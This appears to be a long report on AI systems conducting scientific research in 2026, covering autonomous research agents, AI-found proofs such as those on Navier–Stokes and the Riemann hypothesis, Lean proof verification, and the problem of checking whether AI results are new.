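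Nobody told Kosmos how to choose among the variants in the diabetes analysis, so it devised its own score. It multiplied the probability that a variant is the true cause by one plus points for supporting evidence. Three kinds of genetic data could add a point each, and signs that the variant disrupts the binding of a regulatory protein could add two more. The SSR1 variant received the highest possible score, 1 × (1 + 3 + 2) = 6. Kosmos thus wrote its own evaluator, which people had to do for AlphaEvolve, but the points may not reflect the strength of the evidence.

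Most of Kosmos's mistakes were in interpretation. In the heart study, it suggested that a variant works by disrupting the site where a small RNA molecule binds, but current databases list no predicted binding site there. In the mouse study, it claimed to rule out a competing explanation, but that would have required measurements over time, which the data set did not contain. A human scientist would have wanted another experiment, but Kosmos can't collect new data, so it drew a conclusion from what it had.

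Kosmos made one small finding that researchers later tested and confirmed. In their solar-cell data, it noticed that the current fell steadily as the amount of solvent vapour in the air rose, a pattern they had not reported.

### Sending the papers to peer review

Machine-learning experiments are computer programs, so a system can run them without a laboratory. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with academic partners, proposes an idea in this field, writes the code for an experiment, runs it, plots and analyses the results, writes the manuscript and reviews it. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven such systems, of which only the first version of The AI Scientist covers every stage from hypothesis to peer review.

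The first version of The AI Scientist, from 2024, needed people to write a template of working code for each line of research. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced a version that doesn't need templates. One agent manages a search that tries several variants of an experiment, builds on the more promising ones and returns to an earlier one when a variant fails.

Sakana AI then tested the papers on human reviewers by submitting three, unedited, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Sakana AI reports that one received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the usual threshold for acceptance and higher than 55 percent of the human-written papers. The company withdrew it before publication, as planned.

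People gave The AI Scientist its topic and selected its most promising papers to submit, according to The Decoder. The Decoder puts typical acceptance rates at 60 to 70 percent for workshops and 20 to 30 percent for main conferences, so about two of three ordinary workshop submissions would be accepted. The AI Scientist had one of three accepted, even after people had picked its best papers, and Sakana AI judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The experiment showed that a machine could write a paper that reviewers would accept, but it did not show that the paper contained anything important.

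The AI Scientist works only in computer science so far, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). Jeff Clune, one of its developers, expects later versions to form communities of AI agents that build on each other's discoveries.

### Agents without a set problem

All these systems start from a question, a disease, a data set or a topic, and their developers designed the steps in advance. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, spent months building such tools before concluding that the structure was getting in the way. In the summer of 2026 they dropped it. They wrote a short description of a field, gave a group of ordinary coding agents access to papers and software, and told them to make real progress and not stop. The agents chose the problems themselves. An agent with no memory of the work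 had to review each result, and no program scored them.

The two researchers provided no scientific ideas, but they decided which fields to cover, when to ask for papers and when to stop. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra through four subscriptions that together cost $800 a month. At the prices developers charge for metered use, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

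The agents produced material for 45 possible papers in five theoretical fields, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of experiments in catalysis. The draft on heat reservoirs is typical. Physicists often treat a small system as if it were in contact with a reservoir so large that its temperature never changes. It is hard to determine how large the reservoir must be when two phases coexist, like ice and water at the melting point. Earlier work had shown that, for a system of N particles, a reservoir of a size proportional to N² is enough. According to the draft, the required size grows only as N to the power 3/2 for the systems studied. Ignoring constants, for 10,000 particles that is a million instead of a hundred million.

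One of the other drafts claims to disprove a published conjecture about relaxations, the easier versions of a hard optimisation problem that programs solve first, and includes a Lean proof of its main result. Another, also with a Lean proof, claims that a published analysis of a quantum algorithm fails in two places. Gusev and Bernal Neira have not yet checked that the statements proved in Lean match the claims in the drafts.

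Their evidence for the overall quality is limited because they have read only part of the output. They found no major scientific error in that part. At three working days per item, a full review would take one person more than seven months. They expect the drafts to do about as well as an ordinary batch of human submissions, and call most of the work incremental.

The agents also found a serious mistake of their own. They had built a program that calculates limits on the best possible answer to an optimisation problem and issues certificates for a separate program to check. They reported certified limits for 269 of 289 test problems, but another agent then audited the checker and found that it was accepting steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the checker, withdrew the claim and rechecked the old certificates, of which 188 passed. A new round of calculations raised the number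 to 203. The agents found this flaw before any person had looked, whereas outside chemists had to point out the weakness in the A-Lab's automated judging.

### Papers and insight

King objects that producing scientific papers automatically is not the same as scientific insight. He is mainly criticising the first version of The AI Scientist, whose findings he considers incremental and tightly limited by its starting code. In his view, insight means inventing new concepts, recognising fundamental anomalies, and looking beyond the existing literature.

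He is clearly right about the papers. Reviewers accepted one that the system's developers thought too weak for the main conference. But the best results in this section don't depend on how well anyone wrote them up. Co-Scientist correctly explained how resistance genes spread, which the researchers had already confirmed by experiment. The agents at Purdue appear to have refuted a conjecture that specialists had published, and a wrong refutation would not pass a proof checker. If the draft turns out to match the formal proof, the refutation will be hard to dismiss as only a paper.

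Gusev and Bernal Neira also respond to the complaint that language models can only recombine what they have read. They argue that much human research does the same, and point to a study of nearly 18 million papers. Those that other scientists cited most were largely conventional but also brought together earlier work that is rarely combined. People can check whether a combination is correct, new and useful without settling whether the machine understands it.

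King's standard is also higher than the one the Nobel committees apply. Yamanaka won for a search among candidate genes and Tu Youyou for finding artemisinin by screening traditional remedies, and neither needed a new set of concepts. A system like Robin, given a much harder disease to work on and better luck, could conceivably find something of that importance without insight in King's sense.

His objection does hold for the other kind of prize-winning work. Each of these systems worked with concepts that people already had, even when it chose the problem itself. Refuting a conjecture settles a question that someone else has already stated precisely. None of the systems concluded from a result that didn't fit that the question was wrong, as a biologist might have done with BCY1. Kosmos had the most opportunities to do this, because it analysed raw data from several sciences, but its interpretations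 were its weakest results.

### How autonomous the systems are

King does not assign levels to these systems. The table gives the nearest fit to his descriptions.

| System | What people did | What the system did | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Set the goal, chose which hypotheses to test, ran the experiments | Searched the literature, proposed and ranked hypotheses | 2 |
| Robin | Named the disease, ran the experiments, told the analysis agent what kind of analysis to do | Chose the test and the drugs, analysed the data, proposed the next round | 2 |
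| Kosmos | Set the objective and supplied the data | Chose and ran analyses, interpreted them, wrote reports | 3, within a fixed data set |
| The AI Scientist | Gave a topic, selected papers to submit | Everything from the idea to the manuscript | 3, arguably 4 |
| Agent swarms | Named a field, supplied tools and literature, asked for papers | Chose problems, produced and reviewed results | 4 in theory, 2 in catalysis |

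A system's level has little to do with the scientific value of its results. The most important confirmed result, the bacterial mechanism, came from a system at level 2, while The AI Scientist reached a higher level with a workshop paper. The systems that reached the highest levels worked in fields where experiments can be run on a computer, so they needed no laboratory work.

Software can also carry out research beyond calculation. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes agents that conduct studies with human participants from beginning to end, with a master agent coordinating the method and the analysis. None of the five systems in the table proposed a hypothesis, tested it in a laboratory and revised it without people doing the laboratory work, something Adam had done with yeast nearly two decades earlier. Nor has any of them chosen its own problem and solved it with a result that outsiders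 have confirmed and found important. The swarm came closest to choosing well in catalysis, where it considered more than thirty directions and ranked four laboratory programmes, but nobody has run any of the experiments.

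## Mathematical proofs and physics calculations found by AI

The agents at Purdue had no laboratory, so they could only propose experiments in catalysis, but in theoretical fields they could finish a piece of work and check part of it themselves. AI has gone furthest in mathematics because a machine can try an argument, find that it fails and try another a few minutes later, whereas Eve's biologists needed about a month to prepare a single new test.

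Trying again helps only if the AI can reliably find out that it has failed. Language models are more likely to make a mistake in a long argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the formal proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove a theorem). If the AI had made an unnoticed mistake in one of every 100,000 on average, the chance of getting them all right would have been about 1 in 3,600. A proof checker exposes each mistake immediately, and the AI then has to repair only that lemma.

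Lean dates from 2013, but for years people had to translate proofs into it by hand. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal version of his proof took about 20 years of human work. He thinks AI translation became practical only in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had written in 11 days.

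### How Lean checks a proof

*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces Lean with the theorem that 2 = 2. Lean displays the statement as a goal, and the user types commands that turn the goal into simpler ones until none are left. Here the command `rfl` is enough, because it closes any goal whose two sides are the same by definition. If the user tries it on 2 = 3, Lean reports an error. Another command, `sorry`, closes any goal. Users write it to mark a gap they mean to fill later, so a file can run without errors even if a proof in it is incomplete.

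Lean uses the commands to build a complete proof in which every step applies one rule of logic, then passes this proof to the kernel, a small program that checks each step. It doesn't matter who wrote the commands or how, because a bad command can at worst produce a step that the kernel rejects. Lean can also list the axioms behind any theorem, which reveals any leftover `sorry`.

Most authors start from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. They can cite a standard inequality from it instead of proving it again.

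### What a Lean check leaves open

The kernel checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they care about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An obvious way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. That statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

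A slip that makes a formal statement false is harmless because nobody can prove it, but one that makes the statement too easy to prove is dangerous. For example, if a definition accidentally restricts a theorem to numbers that are both even and odd, the theorem is true whatever it says about them, because no such numbers exist, and the kernel will accept a proof.

Buzzard wants people to ask four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the statement as given or a version with quietly altered definitions, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. People can settle the last three largely by running programs, though this may take a powerful computer. Buzzard couldn't compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor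 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's developers published an account of a kernel bug in August 2026. The usual precaution against such bugs is to run the proof through several independently written kernels.

The first question can require a lot of reading. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's version of the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it means relying on the proof as evidence that the statement is correct.

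A valid Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't mean that a written proof of it is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and returned a valid proof.

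The three researchers also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a method that works for every text, but it has little bearing on a particular paper, where a careful reader can usually work out what an ambiguous sentence means.

A Lean proof also does not mean that anybody understands the argument. On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI solution to that problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. He noted that engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer would change little in practice. On this view, an open problem is valuable mainly for the ideas people develop while working on it, and a correct proof that nobody can follow ends the problem's usefulness without supplying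 those ideas. A prize committee might reasonably take a similar view of a result it could verify but not explain.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, such as water, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out. Viscosity tends to smooth a flow, while the term (u·∇)u can concentrate it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this concentration can ever overcome the smoothing enough to make a smooth flow "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

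OpenAI's proof of September 2026 constructs a flow that blows up while a smooth outside force acts on it. A forced flow counts under Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2000), although most experts leave the force out when they write the problem down, as Howlett notes in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Fefferman lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Two say that smooth flows without a force last forever, either in the whole of space or in a pattern that repeats periodically. The other two say that some smooth starting flow breaks down in one of these settings, and here Fefferman explicitly allows a smooth force. The force must be smooth because a sufficiently violent one could wreck a flow without revealing anything about the equations.

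The approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work had been public since 2024. Tao (2026) explains it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equations can be written as N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the force applied to it, and N stands for everything the equations do to the flow. The construction starts with a gentle flow u₁ produced by a force f₁. It then adds a small, rapidly varying ripple u₂, chosen so that N(u₁ + u₂) is almost the same as N(u₁). The new flow needs only a tiny extra force, but u₁ amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. The process repeats with finer and finer ripples, each starting closer to the moment of blowup. In the limit the flow becomes infinitely violent while the force stays under control.

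Keeping the force smooth is the difficult part. Suppose one stage adds a force with a strength of one billionth that varies on a scale of one thousandth. Each derivative is about a thousand times larger than the last, so the third is about 1 and the fourth is about 1,000. For the total force to be smooth, the added forces have to shrink faster than any power of the scale. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had managed a force with limited smoothness, according to Tao (2026).

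Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their method about a year before the announcement. On 15 August, he and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Anthropic's language models to prove blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Lean confirmed the proof, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, so the pair began rewriting it and released the unfinished version on 7 September. Tao wrote that day that their variant would very probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

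OpenAI announced its proof the next morning. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found it. They took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), which adds up to about a century of work if every agent ran throughout. The run cost about $15 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents both a written proof and a Lean version.

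The written proof and the Lean version don't match. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. A bound on the pressure also differs, both in its formula and in the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues, who compared the two, take no position on whether the written proof is correct. The theorem itself is not in doubt, because Lean checked a complete proof of it. But anyone who wants to learn from the paper why the fluid blows up will have to check the paper themselves or get help from an AI. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the lemma with the code, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

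### The dispute over data

Buckmaster alleged that somebody at OpenAI sent the prompt that started the run only after news of the work with Alpöge had reached the company. Mathematicians working on closely related results had also spent months using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had put unpublished drafts into it. In Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, Buckmaster claims that this work influenced OpenAI's direction.

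Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to the other research. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had accessed these mathematicians' private data, but it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from their use of its products had helped improve its models. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the private work had trained the model behind the proof.

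The denial and the admission are compatible. Even a complete log of the 88 hours wouldn't settle the matter, because it would leave out the model's training. The model didn't need private data to learn the basic strategy, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. But a rumour could have revealed that the strategy was working, which would give a company good reason to spend $15 million on one problem out of many. The proof wouldn't show whether a rumour had prompted that decision.

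### A blowup without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This also settles the official problem, because the force in Fefferman's version may be zero, and it removes any remaining doubt about forced flows. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs relied heavily on AI and have Lean versions. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the Euler proof human-readable and says that the Navier–Stokes paper still needs a proper rewrite, although its strategy is clear.

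The strategy uses a symmetry of the equations. If a flow solves them, so does a copy that is half the size, moves twice as fast, and evolves in a quarter of the time. A flow that repeatedly turns into exactly such a copy of itself doubles its speed at every stage. If the first stage lasts a second, the next lasts a quarter of a second, the one after that a sixteenth, and so on, so infinitely many stages fit into 1⅓ seconds. The team built an approximate flow of this kind numerically and then proved that an exact one exists nearby. Many experts had expected a solution along these lines.

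The first counterfactual test is whether a competent group would have reached the result anyway. For OpenAI's result the answer is unusually clear, because people already working along the same lines reached a better result ten weeks later, though they also depended on AI. It is much less clear whether anyone would have matched OpenAI's result by then with ordinary software.

### The Riemann hypothesis

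On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s where the sum doesn't converge. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a simple estimate. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 18 billion, or one part in 120 million. The proof also covers the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Alpöge calls this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, though many mathematicians use that name for a wider claim.

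Instead of a paper, Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, almost seven times as many as Mathlib contains. He had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he did not publish it. He wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

### Who supplied which idea

Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is the best evidence about the division of labour. Alpöge writes that the argument derives from a method of Stepanov's, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems by showing that such an equation doesn't have too many solutions.

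The method depends on counting zeros with their multiplicity. The polynomial (x − 1)²(x + 1), for example, has degree 3 and is zero at 1 and −1, but the zero at 1 counts twice. Even counted this way, a polynomial's zeros never outnumber its degree. So if mathematicians can build a polynomial of degree 1,200 that has a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 120 solutions. Mathematicians find multiple zeros by differentiating, but for ordinary whole numbers there is nothing to differentiate, which had kept the method from working for the original hypothesis.

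According to the note, Alpöge found the full-scale situation that matched the simplified problem where the search had started. Ideas from that problem then "led us to examine chaining theta lifts". A theta lift converts one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain imitates one extra degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or about a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

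Maier credits Claude with the chain itself, as does Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge gives Claude sole credit only for the length and credits the chain to "us". The difference matters for autonomy, because choosing a length is a deciding step within a strategy, while choosing to build a chain comes closer to inventing the strategy.

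The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result on "Stepanov determinants" as part of a large release, to 16 November. The proof therefore took about six weeks, and it seems to have started from mathematics that a rival company's AI had produced.

The second counterfactual test is whether other competent researchers with the same model would have reached the result without Alpöge. Alpöge chose the simplified problem and recognised what corresponded to it at full scale. A model could in principle make these judgements about where to look, but here an expert made them. But Alpöge can't yet explain the whole proof, so much of the reasoning must have been Claude's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes between this long, expert-guided collaboration and OpenAI's October results, most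 of which came from a single prompt. Until somebody gives the same model the hypothesis with less guidance, the evidence favours joint credit, with Claude's share growing toward the end.

### How people checked it

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions in order. Experts had examined the statement in Mathlib long before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file, which contains the whole proof as raw logical steps. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to Mathlib's statement. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the export.

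Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to Huxiu, Claude wrote con-leche. Con-leche's own proof is open to inspection, and Lean's official kernel and other people's checkers gave the same verdict, so the result doesn't depend solely on a program written by the AI that helped find its proof.

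Volunteers also tested the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by combining Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to formally derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. The inequality uses only school arithmetic and logarithms, so an error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would be unlikely to go unnoticed.

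On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Formal proofs can evidently now be verified very quickly, and AI is speeding up the verification of ordinary proofs too.

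Explaining Alpöge's proof will take longer. Tao expects the process to be slow, though easier because a human author can help, and says the argument appears to use the full power of several modern branches of number theory. Alpöge predicts that others will simplify it massively. People have shortened machine-written Lean before, cutting a formal proof by the company Math Inc. about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. A similar proportional cut would still leave Alpöge's proof at about seven million lines.

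### The October manuscripts

People chose the problems behind the famous individual results and devoted great effort to each. OpenAI's 6 October release shows what a model can do across a whole subject. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Other counts give 375 or 377 results. The company had tried about 4,000 problems.

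OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, but Buzzard warns in his Xena post against reading too much into that. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code proves only a corollary, though Buzzard considers even that impressive. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a headline describing these papers as "checked in Lean" would be misleading.

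By mid-November, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on the whole collection, though he expected the proofs to pass. The released results therefore ranged in certainty from complete formal proofs to ordinary manuscripts that might contain another sign error.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

OpenAI then released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory on 26 October. Physicists use theories of this type every day to calculate the forces inside atomic nuclei, but mathematicians had never proved that the four-dimensional theory exists in a strict sense. In computer calculations, physicists replace space and time with a grid of points. The difficulty is proving that the theory approaches a definite limit as the grid becomes infinitely fine.

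The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and a proof of the "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle can't have a mass arbitrarily close to zero. OpenAI proved existence for the version of the theory without matter particles. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the committee objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on. The mass gap was still unproven in late November.

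The committee's work supplements the Lean check by addressing Buzzard's first question. A program can confirm that a formal theorem follows from the axioms, but physicists and mathematicians must judge whether the object in the theorem should be called "quantum Yang–Mills theory". For a physics prize, this judgement would matter more than the logical check.

### How many problems have fallen

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, which may give a less distorted picture than a list of famous successes. Mathematicians, AI systems or both had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

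The ranking counts only well-known problems, which also attract the most effort from AI companies, so the rate for obscure ones could be quite different. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which is evidence against the common suspicion that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples. A counterexample can be easier than a proof, since one lucky find settles the matter, and blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations is a result of roughly that type.

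### Nine loops

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, said on his blog 4 gravitons that AI would impress him when it solved one of the long-standing problems in his old field. He wanted one that was hard because it needed so much computation. Von Hippel (2026) explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that in mathematics nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. At the end of the month two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had solved such a problem.

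The problem concerns scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. Physicists calculate them as a series of corrections called loops. Each further loop makes the answer more precise and the calculation exponentially larger, so most calculations stop at two or three. The challenge on von Hippel's list was to calculate the ninth loop for a collision involving six particles in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories behind the nuclear forces. A group around Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory had extended this calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

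Claude used the group's method, the bootstrap. Instead of calculating the collision directly, a researcher writes down the most general formula the answer could have, with unknown coefficients, and uses known physical requirements to rule out possibilities. In a simplified example, the formula might be a + bx + cx². If the answer must stay the same when x becomes 1 − x, then b = −c. If it must be zero at x = 0, then a = 0. If it must equal 1 at x = ½, then b = 4, and the only formula left is 4x(1 − x). At nine loops, the building blocks are far more complicated functions, and the answer has more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients.

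*仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, completed a nine-loop scattering amplitude calculation in several days. The physicists gave it a one-sentence description of the problem and after that only asked for a progress report every few hours. Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on every coefficient and cost between $1,000 and $2,000 each. Dixon then verified the result independently, and the files are public.

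Von Hippel's own assessment, in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), is more modest than the headlines. Dixon's group had already explained the method over several papers. Von Hippel had wrongly assumed that a ninth loop would need a new method because the existing one seemed to require too much computing power. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid for the guest post about the challenge, at a mid-range rate for science journalism. Von Hippel has not seen the logs, but anyone can use the same model, so other physicists will soon find out if the company exaggerated.

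By the first counterfactual test, this is the weakest of the famous results, because people would have calculated the ninth loop soon anyway, but it is probably the best demonstration of how little supervision a long calculation now needs. An outsider also stated the question publicly before the run, which King would like. Anthropic could choose among the problems on the list, but it couldn't redefine success afterwards.

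### Who chose, who steered and who checked

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who steered | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI, from the Millennium list | Mainly the 10,000 agents | Lean, and outsiders who compared the code with the paper |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Both, with heavy use of AI | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, Claude increasingly | Several kernels, and experts who had examined the statement |
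| October manuscripts | OpenAI, about 4,000 problems | The model, mostly after one prompt | Lean for some, human readers for the rest |
| Nine loops | Von Hippel's list, from which Anthropic's physicists picked | Claude, after one sentence | Claude by two routes, then Dixon |

People guided the AI least on problems where others had already published a route to the answer, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had for Navier–Stokes and Dixon's group had for the amplitude. The Riemann hypothesis had no such route, and an expert spent weeks finding the right starting point. The October manuscripts weaken this pattern, since most came from single prompts and some address problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. But OpenAI could publish whatever worked, whereas Alpöge needed a result on one particular problem, where an expert's guidance helps more.

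On King's scale, the OpenAI runs and the nine-loop calculation fit level 3, though he wrote that level for machines that run experiments. The Riemann proof, the most important result, was less autonomous. It is closer to level 2 because Alpöge intervened repeatedly and controlled the direction.

The column on checking has changed most since AlphaEvolve, whose users had to write a new evaluator for each problem. Lean can check proofs of any theorem that people can state in it, though Buzzard's example of the finite simple groups shows that stating a theorem can still take a lot of work. No proof checker covers the amplitude calculation in physics, so confidence in it comes from two methods that agree and from a specialist, Dixon, who checked the answer. Dixon's check counts for more than the agreement because both methods came from the same model and could in principle share a misunderstanding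 of the physics.

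## Checking whether a result is new

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not whether somebody has already proved it. To show that a result is new, people have to search for an earlier version and find none, and the strength of that evidence depends on where they looked. Earlier machines have made mistakes about novelty. Adam treated some known facts about yeast as new because its database was incomplete, and the A-Lab's team had to concede that its "novel" materials were not necessarily new to science. People could at least list everything those robots had to work from, which they can't do with a language model.

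### What a language model has already read

Developers train language models on a large share of what people have written, including theses, old conference papers and web pages that few specialists read. Training changes the model's weights slightly with each text and keeps no record of which text had which effect. A model can therefore repeat an idea from a forgotten paper as if it were new, with nothing in its output to alert the user. People do this too, but a person has read far less, and their colleagues usually know roughly what they have read.

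A model may also work out a known result independently. The result isn't new, but working it out is good evidence of ability, as with Co-Scientist's explanation of how resistance genes spread. The finished answer looks the same whether the model recalled the result or worked it out, and even a complete log of the run isn't always enough to tell which happened.

Checking whether a result is new matters more when fewer people follow the problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie on the predicted line. The best previous figure, from 2020, was about 42 percent. Specialists track that record, so they could see that the result was new without a long search. Most scientific questions are not followed this closely, so a machine that works through them in bulk will keep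 producing answers that somebody has already found.

### Open problems that were not open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs an online database of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution.

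A few months later, a team at Google DeepMind measured how often this happens. It ran a system built on Gemini on 700 problems that the database listed as open. After the system checked its own answers, 212 candidate solutions remained, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them. They judged 63 technically correct, but 50 of these answered a reading of the question that Erdős can't have intended, often one that made it trivial. The other 13 were both correct and meaningful. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, so only five of the solutions seemed to be new. The team concluded that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard, and warned of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI.

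Today's models would solve more of the 700 problems. But the share of rediscoveries depends less on the model than on how many of the problems someone had already solved, so a better model would still produce rediscoveries.

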